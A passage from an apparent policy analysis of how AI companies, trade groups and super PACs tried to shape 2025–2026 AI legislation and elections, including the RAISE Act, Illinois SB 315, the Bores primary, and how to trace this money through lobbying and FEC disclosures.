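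Industry groups had pressed hard for changes, and NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. He also said outside groups had paid for online advertisements and text messages against the bill.

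David Dayen of *The American Prospect* noted that Hochul's proposal brought the bill closer to California's law, as the trade group Tech:NYC had asked. The group and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill had held one too, so raising money from an interested party doesn't explain which side she took. Her office told Dayen that New York was leading with "common-sense laws" and that she remained committed to advancing AI responsibly.

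Hochul went further than Tech:NYC wanted, which is the strongest evidence against a simple bargain between them. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reports, citing people involved, that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul may have listened to other companies or decided for herself that two large states should have the same rules. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

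### Illinois's SB 315

OpenAI changed its position in Illinois within about a month. In April 2026 it was backing SB 3444, which would have exempted developers from liability if their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield. According to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), she wrote that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She added that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for an endorsement. By then, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, a stricter bill that would require outside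 audits.

The Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators also amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments set out who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how auditors must protect company secrets. Legislators also made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law, and delayed its start from 2027 to 2028.

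The delay applies to only part of the law as signed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill was still awaiting Governor Pritzker's decision on 1 July 2026. Latham & Watkins says he signed it on 7 July, while NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the date as 6 July.

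The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* and a second amendment each replace everything after the bill's opening words without marking what is new. To trace each change to the person who asked for it, a researcher has to compare the full texts and then match the differences to letters and testimony.

In California, Wiener removed audits from SB 53 just before Anthropic endorsed it, but Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 with audits included. Removing audits was therefore not a fixed condition of its support, at least by 2026. TechNet continued to object that Illinois would make private auditors judge AI safety without established national standards. That argument must have been less persuasive with two leading developers on the other side, although SB 315 passed so easily that nobody can tell whether it needed their support.

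### California's auditing laws

Business groups got a large change they wanted in SB 813, California's voluntary scheme for organisations that check AI safety. The enacted law omits the seven-member standards commission that the Chamber of Commerce had objected to, though the legislature may have had other reasons for dropping it, such as the cost of a new public body.

Encode and the Secure AI Project also asked for amendments, so a researcher should compare the final text with their requests as well as the Chamber's.

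Industry groups had less success with AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors despite their objections. The two laws may have been easier to accept together because neither forces a developer to hire anyone. A company that fears compulsory audits later may have cared more about keeping the scheme voluntary than about the details of the registry.

### A failed veto request and a successful rewrite

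Lobbyists can also fail to get what they ask for. The trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont could have granted that request on his own, but he signed the bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. CCIA may still have won changes to the bill between March and May, so the signature alone doesn't show that its lobbying achieved nothing.

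Opponents of Colorado's AI Act got more of what they wanted. The state passed the act in 2024 to regulate AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The legislature postponed it in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026 amid lawsuits. A state that might lose in court has a reason to change its law even without lobbying, so the outcome is weaker evidence of lobbying's power than it seems. The act also had many more potential opponents than a frontier AI bill because it regulates how companies use AI, not only how they develop the most capable models.

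### Private requests in Brussels

Private lobbying papers can show whether a company asks officials for what it supports in public. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* on documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

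The difference mattered because the act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk and instead gave their developers a separate set of duties. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to limit the burden on these developers, so the outcome cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

OpenAI told *TIME* that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that the act had changed substantially since then. Its answer is plausible, since officials drafting a law on a new technology need help from the people who build it. The paper could have been both useful advice and an attempt to reduce OpenAI's obligations.

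## Using election spending to reward and threaten legislators

Lobbyists have to persuade legislators one at a time, but spending in a single election can change the votes of many. A super PAC that helps a friendly candidate win adds a likely vote to the chamber. Legislators elsewhere also see whom it helped and whom it attacked, and some may change their positions to get its help or avoid its attacks.

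### Why a threat can cost less than a reward

Threatening legislators can cost a funder less than rewarding them, because the funder spends the money only if the threat fails. Suppose a company wants 50 legislators to vote against an audit bill, and each would accept no less than $200,000 in campaign help to do so. Rewarding all of them would cost $10 million. The company could instead threaten to run an $8 million advertising campaign against any one of them, which each would give up $2 million of campaign help to avoid. If every legislator thinks a yes vote would make her the target, all 50 vote no and the company spends nothing. It can then use the same $8 million to threaten them over the next bill.

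The threat depends on each legislator expecting to vote yes alone. If 20 of them vote yes together and the company can afford only one attack, each faces a 1-in-20 chance of a $2 million loss, or $100,000 on average. That is less than the $200,000 each would want for changing her vote, so the threat fails. To deter all 50 from voting yes together, the company would need enough money for five attacks, or $40 million. Party leaders who organise a joint vote can therefore weaken a threat without spending anything.

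Legislators may also doubt that the company would carry out its threat, since an attack after the vote would cost $8 million and could not change the result. A funder can reduce that doubt by attacking somebody early and publicising how much money it has left.

Backing candidates from both parties may help too. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who was once active in California politics argues that a group willing to fund either side has influence even in races where it spends nothing, because politicians fear that it will fund a challenger. This is one person's impression, but it fits how the crypto and AI industries organised their super PACs.

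### The crypto industry's example

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, paid for advertisements against candidates who opposed cryptocurrency or in favour of their opponents, according to The Argument. It and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat who lost California's Senate primary, and $40 million helping a Republican defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee.

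Fairshake also rewarded Democrats. It spent about $10 million each on the successful Senate campaigns of Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. Its candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The next Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. The Senate approved it by 68 votes to 30 in June 2025 and the House by 308 to 122 in July. It is hard to tell how many of those votes Fairshake produced. The House had already passed a broader crypto bill in May 2024 by 279 to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour. Some may have been reacting to the attack on Porter a few months earlier, but others may have liked the bill anyway. The 2024 election also gave Republicans control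 of Congress and the presidency, and Donald Trump had campaigned as a supporter of crypto.

Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him, more than in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. His 2024 loss came in a good year for Republicans and his 2026 win in a bad one, so neither result isolates the effect of the money.

### The two national networks

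Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and shares some of its people. Andreessen Horowitz's founders are among Fairshake's biggest donors. Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who does communications work for Fairshake, runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist. The main super PAC, which launched in August 2025, passes money to its affiliates Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

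Reports of how much Leading the Future has raised differ widely. The group said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS (2026). The larger figure may include pledges or money raised by affiliates. By October 2026, FEC records showed $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The filings are the better guide to what the group received, but a legislator judging the risk of an attack may pay more attention to the $125 million figure.

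Public First has a similar structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, also called Public First, supports both. Their sister nonprofit, Public First Action, sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, Axios reported.

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two donations and says that the group cannot use either to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* noted that many people had assumed the first $20 million would pay for political advertisements. The donations can still support campaigns indirectly. Public First Action has raised $80 million, according to Scripps News, so it can spend Anthropic's half on public education and free other donors' money for campaigns.

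Like Brockman, Anthropic's employees and executives have made personal donations. They gave $5.29 million to AI-related political groups and candidates, according to a tracker by Transformer, including $3.15 million to the Public First super PAC. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of that.

### Meta's committees in the states

Meta planned to put $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into its California super PAC, according to a Politico report cited by the Los Angeles Times. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the project aims partly to counter state regulation of AI.

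A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries, including legislative races and the contest for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta has data centres in Texas, and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for 2027, so the company's interest there may have more to do with power and water than with frontier AI bills. Counts of spending on congressional races exclude this money.

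### Why most of the advertisements leave out AI

An American Mission advertisement promoted Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for an open House seat in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who would help the country beat China. It referred to technology investment but did not mention AI, The Texas Tribune reported. An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Donald Trump's praise for her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

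Both networks want their candidates to win, so they talk about what voters in the district already care about. Praising AI could have hurt a candidate, because a Pew survey found 58% of adults worried that the government would not regulate it enough. Promising to regulate it might have won few extra votes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters.

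A funder can send legislators a message without stating it in the advertisement. Candidates usually notice who is spending on their behalf, as Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune, and may be afraid of angering a group with money for future elections. Voters may never learn what the group wants, so a candidate's victory is poor evidence that her constituents agree with the funder about AI. She can also disagree with the funder later without breaking a promise to voters.

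Some of these campaigns were large compared with the candidates' own. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober before the primary. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a super PAC in the Leading the Future network spent $877,000 supporting his opponent. His opponent might well have won without that spending, given how wide the margin was.

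### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, became Leading the Future's first target in November 2025, a month after he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly win the seat. By late June he was still the only candidate the network had opposed, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

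An early advertisement criticised the RAISE Act, but Think Big's campaign also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future.

The attack brought Bores more support than it cost him, at least in money:

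| Group | Position on Bores | Approximate spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think Big | Against | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and others with links to AI safety | For | $2.5 million |

The amounts for Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC come from HR NEWS, which reports totals based on FEC filings. NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million, but the lower HR NEWS figure agrees better with FEC records. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from those records that the two networks had spent $21.3 million on the race. With the other two groups included, Bores's side spent about $19 million.

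Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, on 23 June, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Kathy Hochul. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting Lasher, more than Think Big spent against Bores.

Leading the Future attacked the sponsor of a strict AI law, and he lost. But the winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a halt to building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either AI company. The campaign therefore failed if its aim was to keep someone who favours regulating AI out of Congress.

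Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash brought him close to winning. Prediction-market prices support part of this account. On Kalshi, a betting exchange, Bores's estimated chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% on the day before the election. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores seems to have gained mainly at the expense of the other candidates. The attack, the news coverage it attracted and the $19 million in support all happened at the same time, so the prices cannot show which of them helped him.

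The money may have had little effect either way. Bores trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April, polls in May were close, with some showing him ahead, and he lost by about four points. Bloomberg's money and Nadler's endorsement could explain a defeat of that size even without Think Big's spending.

Bores's defeat matters less to a frontier AI bill than what other politicians learned from it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send those politicians a signal. Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would support them.

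Sponsoring a strict AI bill brought Bores $8 million in attacks and $19 million in help. A legislator who looked only at the result of the race might conclude that sponsoring such a bill is dangerous. Other sponsors could not count on the same help, because Bores's supporters concentrated on a single race that had become national news. Kovacevich thought a similar battle was unlikely.

### The results in November

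After the general election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The spending figures in the first three rows below come from the same report. Public First supplied its own total.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
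| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Reported spending per candidate | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |
| Spending on congressional races up to 26 October | About $34.8 million | About $24.4 million |
| The same, per candidate | $0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| The same, without the Bores race | $0.6 million | $0.7 million |

The lower three rows are based on FEC filings. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future accounted for $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. HR NEWS puts their general election spending up to 26 October at $7.4 million and $1.1 million. The journalists may have counted slightly different things, so the results are approximate.

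On these figures, Leading the Future spent more on the races than Public First did, although Public First's reported total is higher. The totals probably include staff costs, late spending and gifts to other groups, as well as advertisements for and against candidates. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. Leading the Future's total may also include the more than $2 million it spent on Florida's governor's race.

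Dividing a network's total by the number of candidates it backed therefore gives a misleading price. Public First's $3.7 million per candidate falls to about $0.7 million once the calculation covers only direct spending and leaves out Bores. (Its last row assumes that he is one of the 17; if he isn't, the figure is almost the same.)

Win rates mislead too, because many candidates would have won without help. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 winners out of 48 even if its money has no effect. A second group that backs 17 candidates with even chances should expect eight or nine winners. If it gets 10, it has done better than expected despite a far lower win rate than the first group's, though luck could easily explain such a small difference.

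The first case resembles what Leading the Future did. It backed many candidates in safe seats, and most of those it supported in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays a report by *Wired*. One candidate it backed was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million on her campaign.

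Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* reports that *The New York Times* found the two networks had spent $52.6 million in seats that were unlikely to change party. That total doesn't show how many winners needed help, because a seat can be safe for a party and still have a close primary, as New York's 12th district did. An analyst should estimate how likely each candidate was to win the contest in which the money was spent, using polls or betting prices from before the spending began.

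A funder that wants goodwill can still benefit from helping a sure winner. Truthout, citing *The Lever*, reported that most members of the House Democrats' five-person commission on AI had received unusually large support from super PACs, executives or investors with links to AI. One of them, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, beat a progressive challenger with help from Public First. She has since called for federal transparency and accountability rules for AI.

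Groups that favour stricter rules can also threaten legislators. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by tech workers, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat in the House. He lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group supported with another $300,000. As with Bores, it is uncertain how much the money contributed to his defeat.

### Winners who disagreed and donors who left

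Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor. He then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Their spending had not secured his support on the issue they cared about, and funders who spend lawfully on elections have no way to demand their money back.

Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could harm children. NDTV Profit presents this as a sign that he may not support the network's agenda. His statements are weaker evidence than Donalds's position, because Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework. McAdams's vote on whether a federal law should override stricter state laws would be a better test.

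Funders can reduce this risk by choosing candidates who already agree with them. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI committees were trying to elect "kindred spirits". Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican whom Leading the Future backed for the Senate, said in March that he supported a federal law to block state AI rules. If he votes for one as a senator, the network may have helped to elect him, but it did not need to change his mind.

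The campaign against Bores also cost Leading the Future an expected donation. Greg Brockman had planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI's employees strongly objected. He wrote in an internal message that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here", according to Truthout. Funders can therefore face pressure from their own staff as well as from their opponents, and an estimate of how much a company's founders would spend should take that into account.

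Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. His departure may have hurt the group's standing with Democrats more than its finances. With no Democrats left among its named donors, the group will find it harder to persuade Democratic candidates that its help will not hurt them politically.

By 26 October, both networks had spent far less on the general election than on the primaries, $8.5 million compared with $50.7 million. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. He attributes the retreat to public hostility towards AI and data centres. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked the data-centre boom.

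Leading the Future gave TechCrunch a different reason, saying that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate better known and shape her approach to AI. That is plausible, since most congressional districts are safe for one party. But Fairshake had spent heavily on general elections, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash across its network in October, so it could have afforded to do the same.

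Public hostility to AI also weakens the industry's threat to spend against legislators. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, contrasted AI with crypto, which only a small minority of Americans owned. Few voters had strong views about crypto, so Fairshake could attack a candidate without making crypto an issue. By Election Day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll. A candidate attacked by the AI industry can cite the attack when asking for votes and donations, as Bores did.

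Some of the industry's money went into persuading voters instead. In late August, Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) arm, had about $50 million and announced a campaign to defend data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

Leading the Future has said it will spend again in the 2028 elections, so its unspent money may still worry legislators when they vote on AI bills in the next Congress. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects legislators to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending. Senators not up for election until 2030 or 2032 have less reason to fear either.

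## Tracing the money through disclosure filings

No single public record covers everything a group spends to influence an AI bill. Lobbying, election advertising and nonprofit advocacy each have their own reports, so a researcher has to combine several.

| Filing | Who files | When | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal lobbying report (LD-2) | Organisations that employ lobbyists and spend more than $16,000 a quarter; lobbying firms, for each client paying more than $3,500 a quarter | 20 days after each quarter | Total cost or income, issues, bills, lobbyists' names, chambers and agencies contacted | Cost per bill, position, officials met |
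| Lobbyists' contribution report (LD-203) | Everyone who files an LD-2, and each lobbyist it names | 30 July and 30 January | Gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates and parties; payments for events honouring officials | Gifts to super PACs and state candidates |
| Super PAC report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Committees that raise or spend more than $1,000 a year on federal elections | Monthly or quarterly in an election year | Donors of more than $200 a year, payments, cash | The people behind a donor that is a nonprofit |
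| Nonprofit tax return (Form 990) | 501(c)(4) groups with receipts of at least $200,000 or assets of at least $500,000; smaller ones file shorter forms | Four and a half months after the tax year, or up to six months later with an extension | Total income and spending, grants, political spending | Donors' names |
| California lobbying report | Employers of lobbyists, clients of lobbying firms, and others spending $5,000 or more a quarter to influence state decisions | End of the month after each quarter | Payments, bills and agencies lobbied | Cost per bill, position |
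| New York lobbying report | Lobbyists and clients above $5,000 a year | Lobbyists every two months, clients twice a year | Pay, expenses, bills; some funders of larger campaigns | Cost per bill |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that lobby the EU institutions; no spending threshold | On joining, then once a year | Yearly cost as a range, proposals lobbied on, clients | Cost per law, position |

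The state rows are based on California's Political Reform Act and New York's Lobbying Act, and the EU row is based on a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Reporting thresholds change, so a researcher should check the regulator's current figure before treating a missing report as a sign that a group did not lobby.

### Federal lobbying reports

A person counts as a federal lobbyist after contacting covered officials more than once for a client and spending at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The employer's reported total must include lobbyists' salaries, fees to outside firms, the share of trade-group dues that pays for lobbying, and the cost of anyone else's time spent helping. If a chief executive flies to Washington to meet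 an official, the company must count the ticket and part of the executive's salary, but it doesn't name the executive.

Under the guidance, filers should describe the specific issue as well as give a bill number, but they don't have to divide their total spending by issue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls, an executive order and a bill on data centres' electricity costs, according to Infobae (2026). Its $2.11 million in lobbying spending covered all of them, and outsiders cannot tell how much went to each.

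The reports also list the chambers and agencies lobbied but not the people contacted, so they can't show whether lobbyists spent their time with allies, as the theory of legislative subsidy predicts, or with undecided members.

The deadlines also delay disclosure. Reports for October to December are due on 20 January 2027, after the present Congress has ended. If a company lobbies on the FRONTIER Act in December, the public will learn of it only once the bill has passed or expired.

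The amounts in the reports are fairly reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits a sample for Congress every year, found documents supporting the income or expenses in an estimated 94% of lobbying reports. About 2% of those differed from the documents by $10,000 or more, according to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). The reports are less reliable on lobbyists' previous government jobs, which matter to anyone studying access. About 22% of reports may have left one out.

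GAO checks only groups that file. The law doesn't require it to look for those that failed to register, or to judge whether a report covers all the lobbying. Enforcement is slow. Federal prosecutors received 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 the lobbyists had filed in only about 46% of those cases.

GAO compared lobbyists' contribution reports with FEC data and estimated that 7% of the reports omitted at least one contribution. A researcher can make the same comparison for any lobbyist. Campaign committees must also name lobbyists who collect large sums from other donors and pass them on. The statute set the disclosure threshold for this "bundling" at $15,000, and the FEC adjusts it every January (FEC, *Lobbyist bundling disclosure threshold increases (2025)*, 2025).

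### What the state and EU records add

California's lobbying reports list bills without giving the filer's position on them. The legislature's committee analyses supply some of those positions by naming the groups that registered support or opposition. Together, the two sources show who paid lobbyists to work on SB 53 and which side each group took in public.

New York lobbying filings can reveal donors whom federal tax returns leave out. A group must generally name anyone who gave it more than $2,500 for lobbying in the state if it spends more than $15,000 a year on that lobbying and the amount is at least 3% of its total spending. The rule covers 501(c)(4) groups but exempts charities. The 3% test favours national groups, because one that spends $50 million a year would not reach it until it had spent $1.5 million on lobbying in New York.

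Lobbyists face no direct penalty for staying off the EU register, but they need to register before they can meet a European commissioner. The register can show that a company worked on the AI Act and roughly what its lobbying cost that year. It would not have shown what OpenAI asked for in the 2022 paper that *TIME* obtained.

### Checking the totals for the third quarter of 2026

Nvidia reported $2.15 million in lobbying spending for July to September, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the total at about $7.5 million. The difference determines whether the three together outspent Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*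 (Gold, 2026).

Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Organisations that employ lobbyists can choose between two definitions of lobbying:

- **Method A** uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. It covers federal lobbying and leaves out state lobbying and the cost of advertisements urging people to contact their legislators. OpenAI and Anthropic used it.
- **Method C** uses the tax code's definitions. It includes state lobbying and those advertisements, but counts contacts with far fewer officials in the executive branch, according to *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes* (2010), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. Nvidia used it.

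(Charities have a similar option, Method B.)

Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying Congress, $300,000 lobbying in California and $200,000 on advertisements asking voters to write to their senators. It would report $1 million under Method A and $1.5 million under Method C. Under the guidance, a company using Method C may not subtract the state lobbying or the advertisements.

That makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with Anthropic's. But it can't explain why POGO's total is higher, because each company chose its method before reporting, and the three reported figures add up to $5.79 million whatever they include.

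A better explanation is that POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies. If so, it counted those fees twice, because the companies' own totals must already include them. Figures for the previous quarter support this. The companies reported a combined $4.42 million for April to June, while POGO's growth figure of 23% implies a total of about $6.1 million. The gap was therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, even though the companies' reported spending rose by 31%. Monthly retainers to lobbying firms could produce such a steady gap.

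Infobae's figures for Nvidia contain the same kind of discrepancy. It reports a 53.5% increase over the previous quarter, but the spending in Nvidia's own filings rose from $1.25 million to $2.15 million, or 72%. Adding about $430,000 to each quarter would produce the lower percentage. None of this proves double counting, but a researcher could settle the question by adding up the income that outside firms reported from the three companies for the quarter and seeing whether it comes to about $1.7 million.

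Journalists who simply added up the companies' own reports got the lower total. *The Verge* calculated $5.8 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
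| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |
| Nvidia | Not reported by Axios | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and the second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both used Method A for July to September, so their spending can be compared directly. Anthropic spent about 38% more. A company's own reports can also be compared safely within a calendar year, because a company that chooses a tax-code method must use it for every report that year. A researcher comparing different years should first check which method box the company ticked.

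Anthropic and OpenAI have both quickly increased their lobbying spending from a low base. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI spent $560,000. Axios reported that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, already exceeding the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. Meta's third-quarter spending barely changed from a year earlier. It was $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

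Nvidia's lead over Anthropic is only $40,000, and any state lobbying in Nvidia's figure could account for that. Meta leads each of the other companies by much more, so it almost certainly has the biggest lobbying operation of the four. But Meta also lobbies on subjects such as privacy and encryption, and may spend less than Anthropic on frontier AI bills.

Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times its 2024 figure, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That amount excludes lobbying by the firm's own staff, so it can't be compared with the totals in the table.

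### Following election money to an advertisement

Super PACs must name their donors, so a researcher can follow much of Leading the Future's money to the advertisements it paid for. NOTUS (2026) reported on the filings for the second half of 2025:

1. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. Together they supplied $50 million of its $50.3 million.
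2. Leading the Future passed $5 million to its Democratic affiliate, Think Big. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big another $500,000.
3. Think Big paid for advertisements against Alex Bores. A super PAC must report such spending within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000, or within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last 20 days before an election. Each report names the candidate, the company paid and whether the advertisement supports or opposes the candidate.

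The committees pool their money, so nobody can match one donor's dollars to one advertisement. With four people supplying almost everything, that hardly matters.

Money given to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, is much harder to trace. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future gave the group $5 million as well, but FEC filings don't show what the nonprofit did with that money or who else gave to it. Its 2026 tax return will show total income and spending but not donors' names. If the group uses the calendar year, that return may not appear until November 2027, a year after the midterms.

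Build American AI had about $50 million in late August 2026, ten times the reported transfer. If Leading the Future gave it more, the super PAC's later filings would show the payments. Donors who gave directly to the nonprofit can remain anonymous.

Even the $5 million transfer needs checking. If Leading the Future had sent $5 million each to Think Big, Build American AI and the Republican affiliate American Mission, it would have had at most $35.3 million left, but NOTUS reports that it had $39.3 million in cash at the end of the year. One payment may have come later, or the committee may have had money from another source. Its itemised list of payments would resolve this.

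NOTUS also reports that nonprofits whose advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" need to file only a tax return. But under federal law, a group must report to the FEC if it spends more than $10,000 in a year on television or radio advertisements that name a federal candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The group generally has to name only donors who gave money for those advertisements, and the rule doesn't cover online advertisements.

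Broadcasters' records can help when FEC filings do not. Stations must post details of the political advertisements they sell, including those about national legislation. A researcher may therefore find out what Build American AI paid for an advertisement without learning who funded it.

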